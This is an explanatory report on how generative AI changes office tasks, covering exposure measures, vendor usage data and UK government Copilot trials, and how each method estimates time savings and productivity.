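# How AI assistance affects office work: tasks, productivity and entry-level jobs

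## What is office work made of, and what can AI change in it?

Office work is handling information for an organisation: writing things down, passing them to the right person, keeping records, and arranging for people to meet and decide. Some people do it as their whole job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) groups secretaries, receptionists, bookkeeping clerks, customer service representatives, bank tellers and others under office and administrative support. In August 2026 it projected that employment in this group would fall over the decade to 2035. Secretaries and administrative assistants alone held about 3.5 million US jobs in 2024, according to BLS's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*. Managers, analysts and caseworkers also do a good deal of office work.

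Generative AI is software that produces text or other content in response to a request, and it can attempt much of office work. How much it helps depends on the task, so it is useful to look at the specific tasks office workers do.

Report drafting means turning source material into a document that someone else will read and act on. For example, a housing officer at a city council might have to turn a spreadsheet of repair times, last quarter's report and four emails from contractors into two pages for a committee on why repairs are running late.

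Triage means sorting incoming messages, requests or cases by urgency and type, and sending each to the right place. On Monday morning the same council's shared inbox holds 200 messages. One reports a smell of gas in a stairwell and has to reach somebody within minutes. A parking permit renewal can wait until Friday. A complaint about a neighbour's dog might belong to any of three teams.

Executive assistance means managing another person's email, calendar, meetings, travel and follow-up. If a council's director is stuck on a cancelled train, for example, her assistant has to move two meetings, rebook the hotel, get the papers to whoever will chair in her place, and know which of the people affected will mind the changes.

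One person often does many kinds of office work. O*NET OnLine's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 23 tasks for the job. They include preparing papers for boards, reading incoming memos to decide who should get them, keeping executives' schedules, greeting visitors, processing payroll and ordering supplies.

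### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and they ask what a new technology does to each task before asking what it does to the job. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) applied this approach to computers in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules that a programmer had written. They expected computers to replace human effort in routine tasks such as record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service. They expected workers to become more valuable in non-routine tasks such as legal writing, persuading and managing people, because computers would help them do the work better. A lawyer who can search faster, for example, does better research.

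Their model fits on one line. Write R for routine labour, C for computing power, N for nonroutine labour and β for a number between 0 and 1. Output is then:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Routine work (R) and computing (C) add together, so a firm can replace one with the other, and pay for routine work cannot stay above the price of computing that does the same job. Nonroutine work (N) multiplies the rest, so cheap computing raises the value of an extra hour of nonroutine work.

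US data from 1960 to 1998 fit the model's predictions. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they contained, setting the 1960 average at the 50th percentile. By 1998 the average for routine office-type tasks had dropped to about the 44th percentile, while the average for tasks such as managing and persuading had risen to the 62nd. The shift in tasks could explain 60% of the estimated rise in relative demand for college graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a count of job titles would have missed.

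Word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling software each changed secretaries' duties and contributed to a decline in their numbers, according to a July report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). A word processor does not compose letters, but according to BLS, digital tools let staff prepare their own documents, and managers now do tasks they once gave to an assistant. AI could shift tasks between jobs in the same way, and a study that measured only machines replacing people would miss this.

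In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain that a machine displaces workers when it takes over their task, but the saving may also make the product cheaper, so that customers buy more and the remaining tasks need more people. Technology also creates new tasks that bring workers back in, which they call reinstatement. They attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In the worst combination, which they call "so-so automation", the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, so the worker loses the task and the saving is too small to create much demand elsewhere.

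New tasks are harder to picture than lost ones. *What will our economic future look like?*, a September 2026 explainer from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, uses nursing as an example. Almost no nurses still write charts by hand. Nurses now monitor patients remotely, which none did 30 years ago, and they may soon have to check how well an AI system triages. Similarly, an office clerk might review a sample of automatically routed messages each afternoon and correct the routing rules.

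One part of the 2003 account is now out of date. Autor and colleagues separated routine from nonroutine tasks by whether explicit rules could describe them, because people often cannot state the rules they follow. They quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." They noted that software that learns from patterns existed but had played little part in the computer revolution up to then. Language models are software of this kind, and they learn the conventions of a briefing paper from millions of documents without a programmer spelling them out. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) therefore find the routine/nonroutine split insufficient for generative AI and sort tasks into simple and complex instead. They score each task on the knowledge it requires, the clarity of its goal, its dependence on other tasks and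 the context it requires. A task that scores high on at least three of the four counts as complex.

On that scale an acknowledgement letter is simple, and the paper on late repairs is probably complex. Rearranging the director's afternoon is harder to place because it takes no specialist knowledge but does take a lot of context that nobody has written down, which economists call tacit knowledge.

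### Automation and augmentation

Research on AI and work often distinguishes automation from augmentation. Automation means that AI does the task and a person at most checks the result, while augmentation means that a person still does the task with AI's help. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation.

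The same tool can augment work or automate it, depending on how people use it. Suppose the housing officer writes her committee paper herself and asks a chatbot for a sharper opening paragraph, which is augmentation. The next quarter she pastes in the spreadsheet, asks the chatbot for the whole paper, reads the result once and sends it. That is automation, with her as the checker, and by the following quarter she may have stopped reading the paper before sending it.

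*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, distinguishes a task, such as reviewing a contract, from an instance of it, such as one review of one contract. An office can adopt AI for some instances of a task and not others, so it can automate some of its reports, augment others and leave the rest alone. In the paper's model, automation and augmentation reduce the cost of an instance by the same amount. Augmentation makes the worker who performs it more productive, while automation shifts the work from labour to capital.

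Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) define automation more narrowly in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. They call a step augmented whenever a human verifies the AI's output, and automated only when no human looks at the output before it goes forward. They would call the drafting augmented if the officer reads the chatbot's paper before sending it, whereas the definitions above count it as automated. Neither definition is wrong, but studies that use different ones can report very different shares of "automation" from the same behaviour.

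Checking AI output also takes time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people who used AI with people who worked without it, across a range of occupations. Those who used AI for help along the way worked 24.3% faster. Those who handed over whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, because they spent more of their effort reviewing and debugging what the AI had made. Only about a quarter of the AI users were in this slower group, and newer models have since far surpassed the tools they used. Better drafts need less repair, but someone still has to read them.

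### Chat windows, built-in assistants and agents

Office staff use AI in roughly three forms. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude in a browser, runs in its own window, so the user pastes or uploads material and copies the answer out. A built-in assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook and Word, works inside the program where the email or document is. It can read the thread and offer a reply, and the user normally decides whether to send it. An AI agent does a job of several steps by using software, files and messages itself. In the case of the director's cancelled train, an agent would check the calendar, write to the people affected, rebook the hotel and report back.

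The borders are blurry, since one model can run behind all three and chat products keep gaining agent features, but each form still encourages one kind of use. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that slightly more than half of the conversations it sampled on its Claude chat service were augmentation. Among companies that connect their own software directly to the model, most use was automation. The figures cover one vendor's customers, and most of the most common tasks were coding, so they are a rough guide to how a council office uses AI.

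Agents also matter because they can do several steps in a row with only one human check. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, a person checks the draft. If AI also runs the analysis, a person still checks only the report, with the same effort as before. One check therefore covers more work as the chain of AI steps gets longer, but the chance of an error also rises. It can even make sense to give AI a step that a human does better, because giving that step to a human would break the chain and add another check.

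The order of tasks matters as well as their number. In records of AI use, Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to perform a step when it also performed the neighbouring ones, and that it did less of the work when the steps suited to AI were scattered through a workflow. An administrator's documents are often scattered in this way, with a phone call or a visitor between one and the next. The share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, which researchers call its exposure, may therefore overstate how much of such a job AI will take on.

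### What happens to five saved hours

Suppose an administrator works 40 hours a week, as 66% of executive assistants told O*NET OnLine they do, and spends 10 of those hours drafting. If AI halves her drafting time, including the time she spends prompting and checking, she saves 5 hours, or 12.5% of her week. Even if drafting took no time, she would save only 10 hours, a quarter of her week, because AI in this example does nothing for the other 30.

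Eight such people in one office would together free 40 hours a week, the equivalent of one full-time job. The office could do about 14% more of the same work, since the old workload now takes 280 hours out of 320. It could take on different work, such as ringing the tenants who have waited longest. Everyone could go home five hours earlier on Friday. Or seven people could do what eight did before. That last option need not involve a dismissal, since the office can wait until someone leaves and not fill the post. Even in a shrinking occupational group, BLS expects about 1.7 million openings a year, because employers need to replace people who leave. Leaving a post unfilled doesn't take a job from anyone who already has one, but it does remove an opening for someone trying to get in.

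The five-hour saving is also uncertain, because offices tend to ask for more of a task once it takes less time. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the cost of a task falls by 1%, people want about 0.5% more of it. On that assumption, halving the time the administrator spends on each report leads the office to ask for about 1.4 times as many (the square root of 2). Drafting then takes 7.1 hours a week, so she saves 2.9 hours, not 5. The 0.5 is an assumption about the whole economy, and published estimates run from below one to above one. If the true figure for office reports were exactly one, the office would want twice as many reports and she would draft for 10 hours, as before. Above one, she would spend more time drafting than she used to.

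So the same tool, with the same effect on the same task, could lead to a busier office, a shorter working week or one fewer employee. The rest of this report covers which of these happens in real offices, and to whom.

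## Which office tasks are people giving to AI?

The housing officer and the director's assistant have dozens of tasks between them, and AI saves time only on the ones they give it. To find out which tasks those are, researchers either rate every task in an occupation by whether AI could do it or speed it up, or count what people ask AI to do. The ratings cover nearly every job but depend on the raters' judgement. The counts record real behaviour, but most of them come from the companies that sell the AI.

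### Rating what AI could do

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) produced the most cited ratings. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper used the O*NET database, which splits 1,016 US occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters judged whether access to a language model would let a person finish each task in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. They rated a task E1 if a chat assistant alone would be enough, E2 if it would take extra software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise, including when the model would save time but make the result worse.

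To get from tasks to an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues add up the ratings. O*NET marks some of a job's tasks as core and the rest as supplemental, and core tasks get double weight. Writing E1 and E2 for the weighted share of tasks with each rating, there are three possible scores:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound that covers chat assistants alone. Zeta is an upper bound that assumes somebody builds all the extra software. Beta lies in between, and Eloundou and colleagues use it by default.

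Take an administrative job with six tasks. The job, the ratings and the hours are all invented.

| Task | Type | Rating | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and papers | Core | E1 | 10 |
| Managing a calendar | Core | E2 | 8 |
| Receiving visitors | Core | E0 | 8 |
| Taking minutes | Core | E2 | 6 |
| Summarising incoming reports | Supplemental | E1 | 4 |
| Setting up meeting rooms | Supplemental | E0 | 4 |

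Each core task makes up 20% of the score and each supplemental task 10%. Drafting and summarising are E1, so α is 30%. The calendar and the minutes are E2 and together make up 40%, so β is 30% plus half of 40%, or 50%, and ζ is 70%. None of these scores takes hours into account, so an assistant who spent nearly her whole week at the front desk would get the same three numbers.

Across all occupations, the human raters' scores averaged 14% for α, 30% for β and 46% for ζ. Using β, about 80% of US workers were in an occupation with at least a tenth of its tasks exposed, and 19% were in one with at least half. Scores were higher for occupations that need a lot of writing and lower for those that need science and critical thinking.

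The ratings are uncertain, especially for E1. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and it agreed with the human raters 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But people and GPT-4 each gave E1 to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters who picked 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when E2 tasks counted too, so people and the model agreed better on what AI might do one day than on what a chatbot could do then. The human raters also knew language models well but most of the occupations poorly. They had trouble rating some everyday office tasks, such as meetings, where several people would have to change their habits, and making reservations, which ordinary software could already do.

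The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, made its own index in 2023 and refined it in 2025. Its researchers asked how far AI could automate a task, whereas the OpenAI team had asked about speed. They used Polish labour data, surveys of workers and expert reviews. The material covered nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. The ILO then sorted occupations into four levels of exposure. About 25% of workers worldwide had jobs with some exposure and 3.3% were in the top level, according to Párraga Pérez (2025), who summarised the index for an EU skills platform. Clerical jobs were among the most exposed. The ILO expects AI to transform most of these jobs rather than replace them, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025).

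Women tend to be more exposed to AI than men because many of them work in clerical and administrative jobs. In a March 2026 brief, the ILO found that 29% of female-dominated occupations were exposed, against 16% of male-dominated ones. In the most exposed categories, the shares were 16% and 3%. These figures count occupations rather than workers. The Manila Bulletin (2026) reported from the same brief that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries analysed, and that more than 40% of women's employment was exposed in several of them, including the Philippines.

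Exposure scores are now dated, though. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a critique of the OpenAI ratings, lists three limits: the ratings assume a 2023 model, use an American list of tasks, and treat jobs as sets of separate tasks. It argues that these limits make each other worse. The ILO's Polish data help with the reliance on American tasks, but they still divide jobs into separate tasks. Today's agents do much of what the raters could only imagine extra software doing, so zeta, an upper bound at the time, is probably a better guide now than alpha.

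### Counting what people ask for

A high rating does not mean that anybody uses AI for the task. For that, one has to look at records of use.

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that works on a user's own files and is meant for people who don't write code, according to the trade site PPC Land. Anthropic later sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026. Business process and operations accounted for 33.4% of them and content creation and copywriting for 16.4%, together about half. Personal assistance (3.8%) and meetings (1.8%), the sort of work an executive assistant does, made up about one in 18.

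The sample is large, but it counts moving one meeting and reconciling a year of invoices equally, as one session each. A third of the sample falls under the very broad label "business process and operations". The sample also covers only early users of one company's product, so it leaves out, for example, an office assistant who lets Microsoft's Copilot manage meetings in Outlook.

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, covers chat as well as Cowork. Anthropic sorted conversations by their main output into more than 30 categories. Of the work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, 9% an explanation, 7% an email draft, and 6% an analysis or summary. Requests for help with business correspondence follow the working day, peaking slightly at 10 or 11 in the morning. So of the three kinds of office work in this report, drafting is the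 one people most clearly give to AI.

Email triage hardly appears in these lists because office staff are unlikely to paste 200 messages into a chat window one by one. An organisation that wants AI to sort its inbox connects the model to its own software through an application programming interface (API), where the mix of tasks is different. Anthropic (2026) reports that office and administrative tasks made up 13% of this traffic in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. It took the rise as a sign that businesses were automating email management, document processing, customer records and scheduling. Customer service tasks, such as answering questions about bills, are also common in API traffic.

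Writing also ranks near the top in other companies' data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (OpenAI, September 2025) found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and that writing was the most common use among the rest. Microsoft's researchers studied 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from 2024 and found that people mostly wanted help with gathering information and writing. Office and administrative support was among the occupational groups whose work overlapped most with what the chatbot did. Both studies predate the agents now on sale.

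The AI sellers' figures differ. Fortune (2025) compared OpenAI's study with Anthropic's data and noted that coding dominated on Claude, whereas on ChatGPT the category that includes programming had the lowest apparent user satisfaction of seven. On Claude, management tasks had fallen from 5% to 3% of use, and business and financial tasks from 6% to 3%. Managers probably hadn't lost interest, since management tasks were back at 5% by February 2026, and a share can fall because other uses grew. PPC Land notes that Anthropic advertised at the Super Bowl that February, which brought in many first-time users, and that personal conversations rose to 42% of the total, from 35% in November.

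### How much of the task people hand over

Anthropic also classifies conversations as automation or augmentation. If the user asks for an email and then only asks for a more casual version, the conversation counts as automation, though many people would call that working on the email together. Augmentation covers building on a draft over several rounds, having Claude check one's own work, and asking for explanations in order to learn.

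In chat, augmentation and automation have stayed close to even. Augmentation led by 56% to 41% in January 2025, automation led by 49% to 47% in August, and augmentation led again in November, at 52% to 45%. By February 2026 augmentation was at 53%. The shares changed little over a year in which the models improved greatly. More surprisingly, people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task with one instruction.

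Business use through the API leans much further towards automation, which Anthropic's September 2025 report put at 77% of that use. Anthropic (2026) reported that the share had dropped sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it breaks each job into many small calls that Anthropic labels as separate tasks, so the drop may have little to do with office work.

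How much of the work people leave to AI seems to depend more on the form of the product than on the model behind it. The June 2026 report compared blog posts and articles made in chat or Cowork with those made in Claude Code. The median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher overall and 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same class of model. An office that moves from a chat window to an agent may therefore automate more of its writing without anyone deciding to.

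### Observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combine the ratings and the counts into a measure they call observed exposure. Both are economists at Anthropic, and they use Claude data from August and November 2025.

The measure counts only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for AI and for which Claude gets enough work-related use. A task counts in full if people automate it and for half if they augment it. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

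Suppose people in the invented job with the 40-hour week use Claude to help them draft, let it write summaries by itself, and use it too rarely for calendars and minutes to count. Observed exposure then includes half of the 10 drafting hours and all 4 summarising hours, which makes 9 hours, or 22.5% of the week. Beta, weighted by the same hours, gives 21 hours, or 52.5%. Of the 12-hour difference, 7 hours are due to hardly anyone using Claude for calendars or minutes, and 5 are due to people drafting with Claude's help instead of leaving the drafting to it.

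By the theoretical measure, AI could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was only 33%. The theoretical figure for office and administrative occupations was 90%. Among single occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67%. About 30% of workers, such as cooks and bartenders, had no observed exposure.

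Observed exposure is so much lower partly because the measure gives augmentation half weight. If every clerk drafted every letter with Claude's help, drafting would still count for only half its hours. The measure also includes only Claude's traffic, so a firm that does everything with Copilot adds nothing to it. The rest of the gap exists because some tasks are still beyond the models, and others are held up by legal rules, special software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, raters gave authorising a repeat prescription the highest exposure, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw anyone use Claude for it.

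The ratings do well at ruling tasks out, as only 3% of Claude use fell on tasks that the raters had marked as not feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory also varied the judgement calls in their method, such as how much more automation should count than augmentation, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports comparisons between occupations, such as secretaries and accountants. It doesn't support the percentages themselves, because a different weight could change all of them without changing the ranking. The BLS expects slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure, which is weak support for the ranking.

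Anthropic surveyed Claude users from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage records. On average, these users estimated that the share of their work AI could do entirely by itself was higher than their occupation's observed exposure but lower than its theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that the more experienced workers have built up knowledge of their workplace that an AI would struggle to copy.

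### What the sellers' data leave out

Anthropic matches each conversation to a task, and then to the occupation whose workers usually do that task. It does not know for certain who is typing. When a council's director asks Claude to draft a meeting notice, the request looks like clerical work, although no clerk was involved.

The records also stop when the conversation ends, so they don't show what the housing officer does with the paper afterwards or whether the committee finds it any good. If she takes a finished paper from Claude, the conversation looks like automation even if she then rewrites half of it in Word, while ten rounds with Claude look like augmentation even if she sends the result unread. In Anthropic's reports, Claude itself assesses whether a conversation succeeded.

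The data also underrepresent some workers. Anthropic samples its own API, which leaves out companies that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. In the 2026 survey, about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Women in clerical jobs, the ILO's most exposed group, are therefore barely represented in the survey.

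Interviews can cover some of what the logs leave out. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, which a count of conversations would not show. But these companies are also Anthropic's customers, and the sample would not include firms that tried Claude and stopped using it.

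### How many people and firms use AI at work

Surveys that include non-users give a better measure of how common AI use is. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

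Gallup's figure of a half and the Census Bureau's figure of a quarter can both be right, because Gallup counts people, the Census Bureau counts firms, and most firms are small. For example, if one firm has 90 staff, three others have 10 each, and only the largest uses AI, then a quarter of the firms use AI, but three-quarters of the workers are employed at a firm that does.

Gallup's 53% includes anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year, which could mean asking a chatbot to polish one email in March and another in September. About 70% of that group do not use AI every day. The 16% figure for daily use is more relevant to time savings that recur every week, like the administrator's, but it doesn't distinguish five minutes of use a day from five hours.

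Finally, survey results depend on who answers. Employees know what they do in their own browsers, but a manager answering for the whole firm may not. Some employees use AI without telling anyone, and others use it without noticing because it came with an update to their email program. Surveys can overstate or understate AI use, so a gap of a few points between two of them is no reason to think that one is wrong.

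## How is a productivity gain measured?

Suppose the housing officer finishes her committee paper in two hours with AI's help. To calculate how much time she saved, we need to know how long the same paper would have taken her without AI, which nobody can observe. Every method of measuring a time saving therefore has to estimate this. Some methods use the officer's own guess, and others use the times of colleagues who worked without AI.

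An accurately measured time saving is only part of a productivity gain. Productivity is output of a given quality per hour worked, so the work has to be as good as before, and the worker has to use the time saved to do other work.

Between September 2024 and March 2025, twelve UK government organisations tried out Microsoft's assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and three teams of officials each measured the time saved in a different way. The numbers are dated because AI models have improved a great deal since then, but employers still rely on the same methods when they buy. Constantin (2026) reports in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* that the health service bought Copilot after a 30,000-person trial with a reported saving of 43 minutes per person a day. Across 505,000 staff, that would be about 362,000 hours a day, but only about 84,000 if the true saving were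 10 minutes.

### Asking users

The cheapest method is to ask people how much time AI saves them. The largest of the three evaluations, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), did this with 20,000 licence holders. Near the end of the trial, users chose a band for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Service counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, except the top band, which it counted as 60 minutes. The average was 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year.

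Only 7,115 of the 20,000 people answered the survey. If the rest had saved no time, the overall average would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, since around 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month, but people who get little from a tool are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

Counting "more than an hour" as exactly 60 minutes lowers the average a little, but other factors raise it. The licences were temporary, and 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot, so many respondents had a reason to overstate the time they saved. The survey also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether work had sped up.

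Savings can also vary widely around the average. In the cross-government survey, 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a more recent worker survey, shows a similar pattern. Users' working time fell by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Around half of users reported savings close to zero, a small group reported savings above 20%, and some said that AI made their work take longer. Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the average fall was 1.4%.

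Surveying workers more than once improves the measurement a little. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency surveyed staff before, during and after a government Copilot trial in 2024. Participants thought they saved around an hour a day on summarising, first drafts and searching for information, though checking and editing used up some of the gain, and up to 7% said Copilot added time. But the number of respondents fell from 1,556 in the first survey to 831 in the last, and those who stayed may have been more enthusiastic about Copilot. The agency acknowledged that participants had volunteered, so they were probably enthusiastic to begin with.

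### Keeping a diary

In a diary, workers report on each task separately, which is easier than answering a question about an average day. The Department for Business and Trade used this method in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording every task they used Copilot for, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. It received 300 usable diaries (a 32% response rate), 82% of them from volunteers.

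Diaries have their own errors. Some people entered minutes where the form asked for hours, and others lumped several tasks together, so the department removed those entries. Diaries also rely on a guess at how long each task would have taken without Copilot.

The department's most useful idea was to ask two more questions about each task: did you use what Copilot produced, and would you have done this task without it? If the output went unused, or the person did the task only because Copilot existed, the department counted the time spent as a loss. In invented figures for the housing officer's week, the correction works like this:

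| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | What happened | Raw saving | Corrected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee paper | 3 | 1 | Used | 2 | 2 |
| Summary of a consultation | 2 | 0.5 | Output unused | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chart of repairs by street | 2 | 0.5 | Done only because of AI | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Letter to a contractor | 1 | 0.5 | Used | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | | | | 1.375 | 0.375 |

The raw figures include a saving of an hour and a half for a summary that she threw away. The corrected figures instead subtract the half hour it took. Her mean saving falls from 1.375 hours per task to 0.375, although the figures for two of the four tasks are unchanged.

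The same correction had very different effects on the department's real tasks. These are mean hours saved per task:

| Task | Cases | Raw saving | Unused output counted as a loss | New tasks also counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Editing written material | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
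| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The estimated saving on drafting barely changes, because people used most of the drafts and would have written the documents anyway. Most of the saving on images disappears in the first step, because many of the images went unused. Most of the saving on data analysis disappears in the second step, because people would not otherwise have done much of that work. The scheduling figure is based on 14 cases, so one person's poor results could shift it noticeably.

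### Is new work worth nothing?

It seems right to count the time spent on unused output when measuring a productivity gain. If the officer discards the summary, the half hour spent on it is lost whether she writes another one or does without.

Valuing new work at nothing is harder to defend. Suppose the officer knows what her time is worth. She would not have spent two hours on the chart of repairs, so it was worth less than two hours to her, but she chose to spend half an hour on it, so it was worth at least that much. On that reasoning, the chart brought a gain of between 0 and 1.5 hours, and her mean saving for the week was between 0.5 and 0.875 hours, not the 0.375 hours found by valuing the chart at nothing. By the same reasoning, the department's saving on data analysis was between 0.6 and 1.7 hours.

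METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. To try to avoid overstating the gain, it asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Measured by speed, her gain would include all the hours the dashboard would have taken by hand, even if she would never have built it that way. Asking about value can give a smaller gain, but her answer is even harder to check.

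The argument for the department's rule is that people experiment during a pilot. Someone who has just got a new tool will try it on tasks that don't need doing, so her choice to spend half an hour on one is weak evidence of what the result was worth. But the correction was probably too severe, because the diary asked whether people would have done the task that week without a licence. A paper that someone would have written a week later could therefore count as new work.

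An evaluator can publish every column instead of choosing one, as the department did, though it recommended using the last. I would treat the last column as a low estimate and the one before it as a high estimate.

### Timing the work and marking it

The department also checked its diaries by watching people work. In 11 sessions in early 2025, staff with and without Copilot did the same invented tasks while a researcher timed them. A second analyst scored the outputs out of 5 for accuracy and quality, without knowing which came from Copilot users.

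| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Quality with | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average covers only two or three people, so a single slow worker could explain a difference, and the department treats the results as supplementary. Still, they show why time alone is a poor measure. Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate. If a colleague spends ten minutes correcting them, the office has lost time, even though the person who made them could truthfully report a saving. Copilot users saved only 13 seconds on emails, but the emails were better.

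For data analysis, the diaries showed a time saving even after the correction, but the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate. The diary entries and the test covered different pieces of analysis, so both results could be true. The diary keepers may also have misjudged how long they would have taken without Copilot, or missed mistakes in its output.

The department wrote that it had found no robust evidence that time savings were improving productivity. This leaves open whether productivity rose, because the department also said that measuring productivity effects was not a key aim and that it had collected little data on them. Six colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement, but six people could easily miss a saving of a few minutes a day.

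### Comparing users with non-users

A comparison group lets researchers estimate the time a tool saves without asking workers to guess it. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed staff who had Copilot licences and a sample of staff who did not, chosen to match them on grade and business area. It received 1,716 responses from the first group and 2,535 from the second. DWP then compared how long each group reported spending per day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

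Comparing staff who have Copilot with staff who don't gives the true saving only if both groups would have spent the same time without it. This was doubtful at DWP, which had given licences to volunteers and people nominated by their colleagues. Suppose staff who like AI also take more care over emails and spend 60 minutes a day on them without Copilot, while everyone else spends 45. If Copilot cuts the first group's time to 40 minutes, the comparison gives a saving of 5 minutes, when the true saving is 20. If instead the first group are quick workers who spend 30 minutes a day with or without Copilot, the comparison gives a saving of 15 minutes that does not exist.

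Researchers deal with this by adjusting for the differences they can measure. In simplified form, DWP's model was:

Y = a + b × L + c × X + e

Y is the time a person spends on the tasks, L is 1 if the person has a licence and 0 if not, X is a set of characteristics such as grade, age and job, and e is everything the model leaves out. The coefficient b is the estimated difference a licence makes to the time spent on the tasks among people who are alike on X.

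The estimated saving was 10 minutes without any adjustment, and only 11 after adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health conditions. When DWP also adjusted for how interested people had been in Copilot at the start, the estimate rose to 19 minutes, its headline figure. Interest was by far the biggest difference between the two groups, so leaving it out would have been a mistake. But DWP had no survey from before the trial, so it asked people after months of Copilot use how interested they had been at the start, and using Copilot may have affected what they remembered.

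The 95% confidence interval was 7 to 12 minutes without adjustment and 17 to 22 minutes with all the adjustments. A confidence interval accounts for chance differences in who was sampled, but not for whether the researchers chose the right adjustments. The two ranges do not overlap, so the choice of adjustments affected the result more than sampling chance did.

The 19 minutes appears to be an average saving per task, though DWP describes it as a daily saving across the eight tasks. DWP's separate estimates for those tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and average about 19. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, about a third of a working day, which is hard to believe.

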